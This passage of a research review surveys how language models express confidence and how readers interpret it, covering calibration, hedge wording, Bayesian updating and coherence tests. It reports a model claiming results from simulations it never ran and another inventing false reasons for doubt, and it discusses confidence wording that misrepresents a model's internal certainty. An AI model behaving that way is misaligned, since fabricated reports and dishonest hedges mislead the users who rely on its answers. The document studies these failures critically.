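| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, readers were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the token probabilities separated them fairly well. This discrimination gap is large for all three models. The calibration gap is only 0.024 for GPT-4o mini but large for the other two.

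The choice of questions may explain part of the readers' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions across levels of model confidence, which made them harder than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the selection barely changed PaLM 2's accuracy, from 51% to 50%, and its readers had the highest ECE.

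In the second experiment, the models gave explanations of three lengths, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations of 64 to 115 words, but the extra words did not help readers spot mistakes. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

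The columns for matched wording come from a simulation, as no participant in this experiment read answers from a model that adjusted its wording to its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" if the confidence was at most 0.65 and "sure" if it was above 0.75. They chose these thresholds for the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, readers of GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, and the improvement was a little over half of that in the table. Matching the wording to the model's confidence therefore seems to help, but the experiment does not establish by how much.

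Better beliefs did not lead to better answers, and matched wording did not improve accuracy. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Like the invented reader who can only guess, these participants could learn to doubt an answer but had no better one to give.

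### Acting on a hedge

Beliefs and actions can also come apart because a small change of wording has a large effect on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by each of many phrases, in a simulated trivia task without real model outputs. A selection:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
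| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every listed percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences are unreliable, but the gap between 4% and 52% is too large to be due to chance. "I'm not sure" was also the most common hedge that chat models produced in the same study. If a model says this before answers that are right half the time, people may discard nearly all of them, which hurts them if they have no other source.

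More detailed information about uncertainty can have the opposite effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a 2026 experiment with human participants, compared showing uncertainty for single tokens, for relations within an answer and for the whole answer. Token-level uncertainty made people agree with the model more often but did not help them find its errors. Relation-level uncertainty made them check outside sources less, apparently because they relied on the display instead. A score that compares displayed confidence with accuracy would not measure either effect.

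In a long answer, readers also have to work out which part is in doubt. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people manage uncertainty in such answers, distinguishes hedges by how strongly they express doubt, whose perspective they take and how much text they cover. The phrases in the trivia task differ mainly in strength, so the reliance rates measured for them may not apply to a hedge that covers one clause of a paragraph.

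### Hedging as people do

Readers bring habits from human conversation to a model's text. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that models should imitate some of the ways people communicate doubt. They use "anthropomimetic" to mean imitating human linguistic behaviour, and say explicitly that they do not want models to seem more human. Apart from doubt, people also hedge more when speaking to a superior or about serious consequences, and they strengthen claims to persuade. Listeners know this and allow for it.

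A model's hedges can mislead readers because they may reflect the role in the prompt more than any doubt about the answer. Ulmer's team put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different social settings, such as an employee addressing a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. The calibration of both the models' numerical confidence and their hedges varied widely between settings. The models almost always expressed uncertainty in strict hierarchies, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, but often did not in the neutral setting.

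Ulmer and colleagues want models to use expressions of confidence consistently and also to adapt them to each user's knowledge and tolerance for risk. These aims conflict, because if a model uses "probably" with a cautious user and "possibly" with a bold one for the same confidence, the two users can't compare what they were told. The team also recommends explaining the reasons for doubt, which avoids this conflict because each user can decide how much the reasons matter.

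Developers also can't learn what readers conclude by asking which answers they like. Ulmer and colleagues describe earlier findings that reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, score unhedged statements above hedged ones. Training a language model on those scores encourages false certainty. The reward based on readers' forecasts penalises it, because a reader who believes a confident mistake gives the true answer a low probability.

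### Different readers, different stakes

A score based on readers depends on what they already know. An expert who knows the diagnosis will forecast it correctly even after reading nonsense, so the nonsense will look well calibrated. Band and colleagues therefore told readers to ignore their own knowledge. In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, knowledge seemed to matter little. Readers of GPT-3.5's output who rated their expertise above 50% had an ECE of 0.289, compared with 0.292 for the rest. But these were lay people rating themselves, so we can learn little from the comparison about how specialists read. The reasonable answer is to test the people who will use the system and report each group separately, which means a model will no longer have a single calibration score.

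Stakes raise a different difficulty, since the same hedges helped the invented reader when looking things up took little effort and harmed her when it took a lot. Defenders of the view can reply that the text only has to convey probabilities, which readers can weigh against their own stakes. The theory supports this reply, because the guarantee covers every loss function if the reader's whole forecast is calibrated. But the theory also assumes that she always picks the option with the lowest expected loss, and that the stakes do not affect how she reads. The second assumption is plausible for percentages but fails for hedges. Ulmer and colleagues report that people take "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two are equally common.

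### Simulated readers and people

Testing every version of a model on people is slow, so this view relies on simulated readers, which may not read as people do. Claude closely matched human readers on TriviaQA, but Band and colleagues had selected those readers carefully. Of 117 crowdworkers, 32 passed a first test, and the best 15 on a second did the main task. The team then removed the labels of five whose agreement with Claude had fallen too low. It also told the readers to take the text literally and showed them the correct answer beside each paragraph. Even so, their confidence correlated with Claude's at only 0.63 for the final model.

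Simulated readers were justified for this kind of text because the trained model mostly wrote percentages, which leave little to interpret, and because the final test still used people. That justification does not extend to long explanations with a few hedges, where human confidence rises with the number of words. A simulated reader that only extracts probabilities would miss that effect, so training a model with that reader would not prevent it.

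### Useful but untrue

The most serious objection is that a wording can improve readers' decisions while misreporting the model's internal confidence. If readers add ten percentage points to any confidence a model states, a model that is right 70% of the time must write "60%" for them to reach the correct belief. The readers would be calibrated, but "60%" would understate the model's accuracy. It would also be unfaithful if the model's internal confidence is 70%.

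The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues produced a real example of untrue wording. The prompts told GPT-3.5 how sure to sound, regardless of its confidence. It had correctly answered a physics question by saying that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by endorsing a different answer. The expressed doubt might have lowered a reader's confidence by a suitable amount, but the reasons given for it were false.

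One defence is that words mean what their audience takes them to mean, so a model that is 70% confident can honestly say "60%" if everyone reads that as 70%. This works only for a fixed audience, because the text may also reach a reader who interprets the number differently or a program that takes it literally, and the adjusted number is then wrong. A better reply is that developers can often correct readers' mistakes without distorting the reported confidence. In the same experiment, cutting a long explanation down to the answer and its hedge lowered readers' confidence without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

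## The view that confidence must follow the evidence

On the fourth view, a model's expressed confidence should depend on the evidence available to it. Its confidence should change when relevant evidence changes, in the right direction and by an appropriate amount, and otherwise stay the same. This property is evidence responsiveness. GPT-3.5's invented doubt about the two carts did not meet this standard because nothing in the physics supported it, though it may have left some readers with a suitable level of confidence.

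### One source and two sources

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a model can consult independent sources that are each right 90% of the time. Bayes' rule, which sets out how evidence should change a probability, gives the confidence that each set of sources supports. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim $H$ is true divided by the probability that it is false. For evidence $E$,

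$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

The odds that the claim is true start at 1. Each source is nine times as likely to support the claim if the claim is true as if it is false, so each supporting source multiplies the odds by 9 and each opposing source divides them by 9.

| Evidence | Odds | Supported confidence |
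|---|---|---|
| One source supports the claim | 9 | 0.90 |
| Two sources support it | 81 | 0.99 |
| One supports it, one opposes it | 1 | 0.50 |

Suppose a model always repeats the first source's answer and states 90% confidence. On a test with one source per question, it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. No other score on this test would distinguish it from a perfect Bayesian, which would also state 90% confidence on every question.

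Adding a second source to each question does not change the ECE, because the model's confidence stays at 90% and it is still right 90% of the time overall. The two sources agree on 82% of the questions, where the model is right 98.8% of the time, and conflict on the other 18%, where it is right half the time. The AUROC (0.5) and the Brier score (0.09, compared with 0.055 for the Bayesian) do reveal a problem, as they do for any constant confidence. Scoring the two situations separately shows that the model's confidence is 9 points too low when the sources agree and 40 points too high when they conflict.

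This is ordinary calibration within subgroups, as a defender of scoring by accuracy could point out, but someone has to vary the evidence to create those subgroups. Some tests of whether confidence follows the evidence also need no answer key. For example, confidence should fall when a second source contradicts the first, and a tester can check this without knowing which source is right.

### Changing the documents

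Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the passage that came with a question. They started from the supporting passages in three sets of questions, had a language model rewrite them in several ways, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for an answer and a stated confidence. Both models are now old, and the GPT-4o results come from only 200 questions per set. On the science exam questions of SciQ, average confidence and accuracy were:

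| Passage | GPT-3.5, confidence | GPT-3.5, accuracy | GPT-4o, confidence | GPT-4o, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Supporting | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| About half of the supporting passage | 0.928 | 0.770 | 0.948 | 0.820 |
| Supporting, plus denials of half its sentences | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Every sentence replaced by a conflicting one | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
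| Taken from another question | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.861 | 0.700 |
| Right answer reached by a guess or a vague memory | 0.835 | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.880 |

Supporting passages raised confidence, and half a passage raised it by less, as it should. Adding the denials had almost no effect, even when there were as many denials as original sentences. This problem doesn't show up in the ECE, which for GPT-4o was 0.073 with the supporting passage and 0.072 with the self-contradictory one. The result resembles the model that always writes "90%", but GPT-4o already knew the answers to most of these questions, so it may have ignored the denials because it recognised them as false. With the invented sources, there was no background knowledge to settle the conflict.

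Results for passages that were false throughout are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues expected confidence to fall, but found a statistically significant fall only for GPT-4o's stated confidence. However, the models stated confidence in whatever answer they gave, which could change with the passage. If a false passage leads a model to switch from "oxygen" to "nitrogen", the passage supports high confidence in "nitrogen". On grade-school mathematics problems, false reasoning raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. This is alarming for users, but the model may be relying too heavily on its sources rather than ignoring them. A cleaner test would ask for the probability of the same answer with each passage.

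This view and the one based on accuracy disagree about irrelevant passages. A passage about another topic contains no evidence about the answer, so under this view confidence should not change. GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy both fell by 14 points. Accuracy fell because the passage distracted the model, so an analyst who judges expressed confidence by accuracy would approve of the lower confidence. Passages from a different dataset distracted the models less, and confidence stayed closer to its original level.

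The last row of the table shows that a model can be accurate even if it responds to evidence in the wrong way. Every guess in the experiment happened to be right. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 15 points, so it used the guesses, but it stated slightly less confidence than it did without a passage. A model that fully trusted anonymous guesses would have done well here but would fail wherever guesses are often wrong.

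In a further test, all the passages contained the right answer, but some were more trustworthy than others. One might cite an authoritative source and the other an anonymous post, or one a controlled experiment and the other a casual observation. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger, so they did respond to signs of reliability, but their token probabilities did not consistently rise.

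### Tasks with a known Bayesian answer

These experiments can show that confidence changed in the right direction, but not whether it changed by the right amount, because nobody knows exactly how much a paragraph about photosynthesis should raise it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes a task, ProteinWorld, in which the right amount can be calculated. A program generates eight classes of protein, eight attributes and six laboratory experiments, all with made-up names so that the model cannot rely on memory. The prompt gives the initial probability of each class and the exact distributions that link classes to results. After each experiment, the model states a probability for every class, and the researchers compare these with the values given by Bayes' rule.

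Without a reasoning mode, all five models tested did badly. Even in the simple version, where a formula gives the exact answer, their final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, an error that counting right answers would not reveal. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact probabilities in the simple version, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

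In the hard version, where the probabilities have to be computed by numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need but reported the output of simulations it had not run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the Bayesian. These results show that a language model can update by Bayes' rule. They show less about everyday confidence, because the prompt supplied every number the rule requires and asked directly for the result, whereas a user who pastes in two conflicting articles supplies no such numbers.

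Better inference also does not guarantee better forecasts. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters in conversations that presented evidence turn by turn. Larger models were better at estimating a hidden quantity and occasionally matched the Bayesian answer, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of outcomes that depended on that quantity.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoided the need for outside numbers by taking them from the model itself. In one of their examples, a speaker names a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For two options $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, they compute

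$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between two quantities, here over 6,460 cases. Both are computed from the model's token probabilities. The first compares the probability of the evidence after one author's name with its probability after the other's. The second is how far the evidence shifts the odds between the two names. By Bayes' rule, the two quantities should be equal.

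Among base models with up to 15 billion parameters, the coefficient generally rose with size. For the Llama 3 family, it was 0.66 with 1 billion parameters and 0.74 with 8 billion. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, and would be perfect even if every update were a tenth of what it should be. The slope of observed against expected updates does reflect their size, and it was below 1 for every model. A 15-billion-parameter Qwen model had a slope of 0.48. With that slope, a source that should raise confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it only to about 0.74. About a quarter of this model's updates also went in the wrong direction.

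The models' beliefs may not account for the whole shortfall. Imran and colleagues link it to the evidence sentences being much less probable as text than the short names. The probability of a string depends on more than whether the statement is true, as with "Canberra" and its paraphrases. Any noise in the expected updates would also flatten the slope. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extended the coefficient to beliefs that a model states in words, which are closer to what users read.

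### Changes that can be predicted in advance

Another test, which requires neither an answer key nor a known Bayesian answer, is whether a believer's expected future confidence equals their present confidence. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and every rational believer satisfies it. If an observer can predict from someone's present opinion alone that their confidence will rise or fall on average, that person is not updating rationally. For example, suppose one source has supported a claim and a Bayesian now has confidence 0.9. A second source has an 82% chance of agreeing, which would raise the confidence to about 0.99, and an 18% chance of conflicting, which would lower it to 0.5. Weighted by their chances, these two outcomes average 0.9.

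He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement by fitting a straight line over many questions:

$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{before}}+\varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is the model's expressed belief on a scale from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon$ is the part the line does not explain, and the score is the estimated slope $\beta_1$. If beliefs of 0.7 rise to 0.8 on average and beliefs of 0.3 fall to 0.2, the score is 0.5. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which the team calls belief entrenchment.

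Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step. The score computed from these ratings was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and system prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. At the forecast average, a 40-point gap between two beliefs would widen by only about 1.5 points per step, but this could add up over a long chain.

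When each model instead debated a copy of itself about the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Further reasoning therefore does not always lead to entrenchment. Telling the models to think critically made little difference, with an average score of 0.072, compared with 0.075 when they had no instruction and 0.082 when they were told to stick to their first opinion. Oddly, the three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning all occurred when models were told to stick to their first opinion.

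A positive score has two other possible explanations. A text may begin tentatively and end firmly for style, and the judge would mistake this for hardening belief. Or a model may start out too cautious and correct itself, so that moving from 0.7 to 0.9 and from 0.3 to 0.1 is a predictable improvement. He and colleagues have evidence against the second explanation in forecasting, where combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. A score of 0.04 corresponded to forecasts slightly worse than always predicting 50%. They did not find this link for paper reviews.

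The score also cannot detect a model that ignores evidence completely. If the model's beliefs never change, every difference is zero and so is the slope, which is the ideal result. The experiments added only the model's own reasoning, with no outside evidence. The Martingale Score therefore tests whether changes in confidence are predictable, and a separate test is needed to check whether confidence changes in response to new evidence.

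### Pressure from a user

A user who says "I don't think that's right" may or may not be giving evidence. Suppose a model has confidence 0.9 in the claim being denied. If such users are right half the time, the denial carries no information and the confidence should stay at 0.9. If they are right 70% of the time, it should fall to 0.79. It should stay at 0.79 if the same user repeats the denial twice, because the repetitions are not independent evidence. A model that treated all three denials as independent would lower its confidence to 0.41 and abandon the claim.

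*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracked stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5, over several rounds of persuasion. When a model eventually gave up a belief, its confidence had declined gradually beforehand, and beliefs with lower initial confidence were more vulnerable. Asking for a confidence score with each answer made the models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The paper suggests that stating a score may bring out doubt that would otherwise stay hidden, or that the extra task may make it harder to hold on to a belief.

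A model that counts each repetition as new evidence would show this gradual decline, but so would a model that weighs each new argument properly, since persuasive messages can contain real arguments. Telling the two apart requires comparing messages that add a reason with messages that only repeat the claim. Asking the model for its confidence is a more direct problem for evaluation, because a test that requests a score at every turn may change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

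### Do the confidences fit together?

Confidence that follows the evidence should also be coherent, meaning it obeys the rules of probability. If no draw is possible, a forecaster who gives one team a 60% chance of winning a match and the other 50% has made a mistake whatever the result. Someone could sell this forecaster a bet on each team for a total of 1.10, and the two bets together would pay only 1 whichever team won. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

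In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) built a set of metrics called C1 around this idea. They argue that confidence which breaks the rules cannot be a probability, even if its calibration looks good on average. Their main experiments used one 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model with up to 1,500 questions per test. They compared the model's stated confidence, the agreement among 16 sampled answers, and the probability the model gave the word "True" when checking its own answer.

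C1 has three coherence tests. The normalization test requires the confidences in all the different answers to a question to add up to 1. The conjunction and entailment tests use two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Under the conjunction test, a model that is 80% sure who the director is, and 90% sure of the birthplace once it knows the director, should be 72% sure of the full answer (0.8 × 0.9). The entailment test requires only that confidence in the full question be no higher than confidence in the second step with the correct director given, since the full question seems strictly harder. Two further tests check that confidence stays the same when only the wording of the question or answer changes.

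| Test | Stated confidence | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, average distance of the total from 1 | 5.055 | 0, by construction |
| Conjunction, average gap | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Entailment, share of questions that break the rule | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Reworded question, average gap | 0.025 | 0.163 |

Stated confidence looks much more coherent on the last three tests only because the model almost always stated a number near 1. A model that always states 1 passes the conjunction test, since 1 × 1 = 1, and also passes the entailment and rewording tests. But stated confidence failed the normalization test. The model gave several different answers to the same question in different samples and stated a confidence near 1 for each, so the confidences added up to about 6. On short factual questions, stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, and its AUROC was only 0.559, compared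 with 0.825 for sampling agreement.

No signal passed all the tests it could have failed. The probability of "True" did about as badly as stated confidence on normalization, with an average distance of 4.132, and about as badly as sampling agreement on conjunction, with an average gap of 0.268.

Matta and colleagues interpret the 31% as incoherence inside the model that saturated scores conceal. They add the caveat that a violation can come either from incoherent beliefs or from an estimator that fails to reflect the model's beliefs. Sampling agreement measures how often the model gives an answer, and treating that frequency as belief is an assumption.

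Another weakness of the entailment test is that perfectly coherent beliefs can fail it. Suppose a model has 90% confidence that Anna directed a film and 100% confidence that Anna was born in France, but the director was really Beth. When asked where the film's director was born, the model should have at least 90% confidence in "France". If it is then told that Beth was the director, it might reasonably have 50% confidence in its best guess, "Spain". The test counts this as a violation, but the two confidences concern different answers and rest on different evidence. The conjunction test has the same problem because it multiplies by the model's confidence that Beth directed the film, while the answer "France" came from its confidence that Anna did.

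Chance also produces some violations. If the long-run agreement rate among answers is 50% for both the full question and its second step, two sets of 16 samples will still put the second step lower about 43% of the time. To rule out noise, the team compared results from 4, 8 and 16 samples and found that the differences between reworded questions grew rather than shrank as the number of samples increased. They report no such check for entailment, so the 31% is better read as a rate of warning signs than as a rate of irrational belief. In smaller tests of five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points.

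The paper's results only partly support its further claim that interventions which improve calibration leave the coherence failures unchanged. Asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average conjunction gap from 0.244 to 0.144, but its sensitivity to the wording of questions hardly changed, from 0.498 to 0.488.

Filbry and colleagues used comparisons without the entailment problem. They asked models about future events, such as whether a film would get a rating of at least 95%, which cannot be more likely than a rating of at least 90%. When they asked each question in its own chat, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule being tested, for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the same questions in one chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for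 Gemma 4 31B. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting set of beliefs to apply them to.

Matta's team insists that incompatible answers are inconsistent even in separate chats, just as a person is inconsistent who gives one chance of rain in the morning and an incompatible one in the afternoon. They are right about a company that sends each question to a model separately and combines the answers, since it will receive the inconsistent numbers. But the large improvement within one chat suggests that asking related questions together would help.

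### Same question, different answer

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) defines three properties of confidence that changes only for a reason, and applies them to a model's answers. Robustness means that confidence stays the same when only the wording of the instructions changes. Stability means that it stays the same across answers with the same meaning, and sensitivity means that it differs between answers with different meanings. All three can be checked without knowing which answer is right.

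A simulation shows why the usual scores are not enough. It gave each of 100,000 imaginary questions a level of difficulty and ten answers, each with a chance of being right. One method of estimating confidence used the question's difficulty but not the answer. It scored well on the usual measures, with an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, but its sensitivity was zero. Such a method would give the same confidence to Canberra and to Sydney as the capital of Australia.

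The team then tested ten real methods on 11 models and four sets of factual questions, with ten versions of the instructions and ten sampled answers per question. They left out sampling agreement because their metrics already compare samples. Some averages over all the models, where 1 is the best possible value for robustness and stability:

| Questions and method | ECE | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
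|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| SciQ, probability of "True" | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| PopQA, stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| PopQA, probability of "True" | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

On SciQ the two methods have the same ECE, but stated confidence barely depended on which answer the model had given. As in C1, the high robustness and stability of stated confidence are therefore weak evidence of its quality, because a number that rarely changes will rarely change for the wrong reason.

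C1 seems to contradict the stability result, because it found that stated confidence could differ by the largest possible amount between answers with the same meaning. But the two studies used different models and measured variation differently. C1 subtracts the lowest confidence in a group from the highest, while Xia and colleagues subtract the standard deviation from 1. A single outlier therefore affects C1's measure much more. If 15 answers have a confidence of 1 and one has 0, C1's method gives the largest possible spread, while the other gives a stability of 0.76.

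Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are different answers to the question about Australia, but both are wrong, so both should get low confidence. The metric also ignores direction, so a method that gave Sydney 0.9 and Canberra 0.1 would score the same as one that did the reverse. The very low sensitivity of stated confidence is still worrying on PopQA, where models make many mistakes and an ECE of 0.61 shows that they made most of them with high confidence.

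### Coherent and wrong

A model's confidences can pass every test of coherence and updating and still be badly wrong. Suppose the two sources are right only 60% of the time, but the model treats them as right 90% of the time. It states 0.9 for a claim from one source, 0.99 when the two agree and 0.5 when they conflict, as Bayes' rule requires under that assumption. But the claims it gives 0.99 are true only 69% of the time. Its confidences are consistent with one another, so only a comparison with outcomes, or independent knowledge of the sources, would reveal the error.

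Outside constructed tasks, analysts rarely know exactly how reliable their sources are or whether they are independent. Two news articles that agree may both come from the same press release, in which case they support a confidence of 0.9 rather than 0.99. An analyst can usually still judge whether confidence should rise or fall. A model's confidence in a drug should fall when new input shows that a journal has retracted the main trial, and it should not rise because the user has asked the same question again.

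## What probability a hedge stands for

An analyst needs a probability for each hedge to score hedges against accuracy or sampling agreement, or to check whether a model's confidence fell by the right amount when "probably" became "possibly". That probability could come from a survey of what most readers understand by the word, from the particular reader who will act on the text, or from the model's own usage. Under the last option, if a model writes "possibly" only when it is 90% confident, then "possibly" means 90% in its text.

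### A serious possibility

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent of the CIA what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

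Kent and a colleague drew up a scale to prevent this. Their first attempt started from 11 phrases and gave each one odds, but they decided that the distinctions were too fine for the evidence or the reader. The second started from the numbers and had five steps between impossibility and certainty: almost certainly not (7 ± 5%), probably not (30 ± 10%), chances about even (50 ± 10%), probable (75 ± 12%) and almost certain (93 ± 6%). The steps leave gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 15% has no phrase for it.

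Kent kept "possible" off his scale, reserving it for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to forbid modifying it with words such as "serious". He noted that in ordinary speech "possible" can also mean a low probability, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20%, and that adjectives can push it much higher. Colleagues he called "poets" objected that many readers would miss the intended precision anyway. A later test of 23 NATO officers supported their objection, since the officers knew Kent's scale but did not follow it.

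### How far readers differ

Studies of language models often take their probabilities for hedges from *Perception of Probability Words*, a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, who asked his social media contacts in 2019 what probability each of 17 phrases suggested. The 123 people who replied were mostly undergraduates. Yona's and Liu's teams checked their judge models against this survey, so their faithfulness scores depend partly on how these respondents interpreted the phrases. The CIA has also surveyed its analysts and policy officers, and its *Def of Estimative Expressions* lists the most common answer for each phrase and the share of people who answered within 10 points of it.

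| Phrase | Kent's scale | Survey of 2019, median and middle half | CIA analysts, most common answer | Analysts within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 63–87% | 70% (65–75%) | 70% | 83% |
| "Unlikely" | 20–40% | 20% (10–30%) | 20% | 80% |
| "We believe" (CIA survey: "believe") | 63–87% | 75% (65–85%) | 70% | 55% |

The typical answers agree well, which helps anyone who wants to use an average, but the spread around them varies greatly between phrases. In the 2019 answers, the middle half were all exactly 50% for "about even" but covered 20 points for "we believe". Respondents in the CIA survey still disagreed about "serious possibility". The most common answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officers, and only about half of each group came within 10 points of their group's most common answer.

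The averages from these surveys, such as 0.69 for "probably", are also more precise than the answers behind them, because many people round their estimates. About 86% of the answers in the 2019 survey ended in 0 or 5. Adam Kucharski found the same habit in an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants (Thimons, 2026, *Tidy Tuesday*). In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, he reports that more than half of their estimates were multiples of 10 and that one person in five rounded every estimate.

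### When readers have the official scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a scale on which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some readers had no guidance, some could consult the scale, and some saw the number in the sentence itself, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The last group's estimates agreed best with the official meanings. Access to the scale helped less, perhaps partly because people seldom look at it. In one online survey by Budescu's group, participants opened the scale only about one time in eight.

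Assigning a single probability to each phrase ignores differences between readers and the effect of the subject. For example, readers take "possible" to mean a different probability for deafness than for insomnia.

### One word, two readings

The probability assigned to a hedge can determine which model looks better calibrated. For example, two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions, marking 60 answers "likely" and 40 "almost certain". Both get 38 of the "almost certain" answers right, which matches a reading of that phrase as 0.95. Model A gets 39 of its "likely" answers right (65%) and model B gets 48 right (80%), so A looks better calibrated if "likely" is read as 0.65, and B does if it is read as 0.80.

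| Reading of "likely" | ECE, model A | ECE, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Half of readers 0.65, half 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

If "likely" is taken to mean a probability of 0.65, model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is underconfident, but if it is taken to mean 0.80, model A is overconfident and model B is perfectly calibrated. Both values fall within Kent's range for "likely".

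### Phrases as distributions

The last row of the table uses an idea from *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025), which represents each phrase by a probability distribution over confidence levels instead of a single number. "Maybe" could be a curve that peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. The paper fits beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to survey answers. Each curve can cover both the range that one person has in mind and the differences between people.

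In ordinary ECE, each answer goes into one bin. Here, it is divided among all the bins in proportion to the probability that its phrase gives to each. If $P(S\in I_m\mid x_n)$ is the share of answer $n$ that falls in bin $m$, and $y_n$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the accuracy and weight of the bin are

$$\hat r_m=\frac{\sum_n P(S\in I_m\mid x_n)\,y_n}{\sum_n P(S\in I_m\mid x_n)},\qquad \hat p_m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n P(S\in I_m\mid x_n)$$

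The ECE is again $\sum_m \hat p_m\,|\hat r_m-\hat g_m|$, where $\hat g_m$ is the average confidence in the bin. If each phrase stands for a single number, the formulas reduce to the usual ones. In the example, half of every "likely" goes into a bin at 0.65 and half into a bin at 0.80. For model A, the first half has no gap and the second has a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045.

Representing the twelve phrases as overlapping curves also makes the reliability diagram a smooth line, where fixed numbers would give at most twelve points. Wang and colleagues use 100 bins and show that this line, unlike the diagrams discussed earlier, hardly changes with the number of bins.
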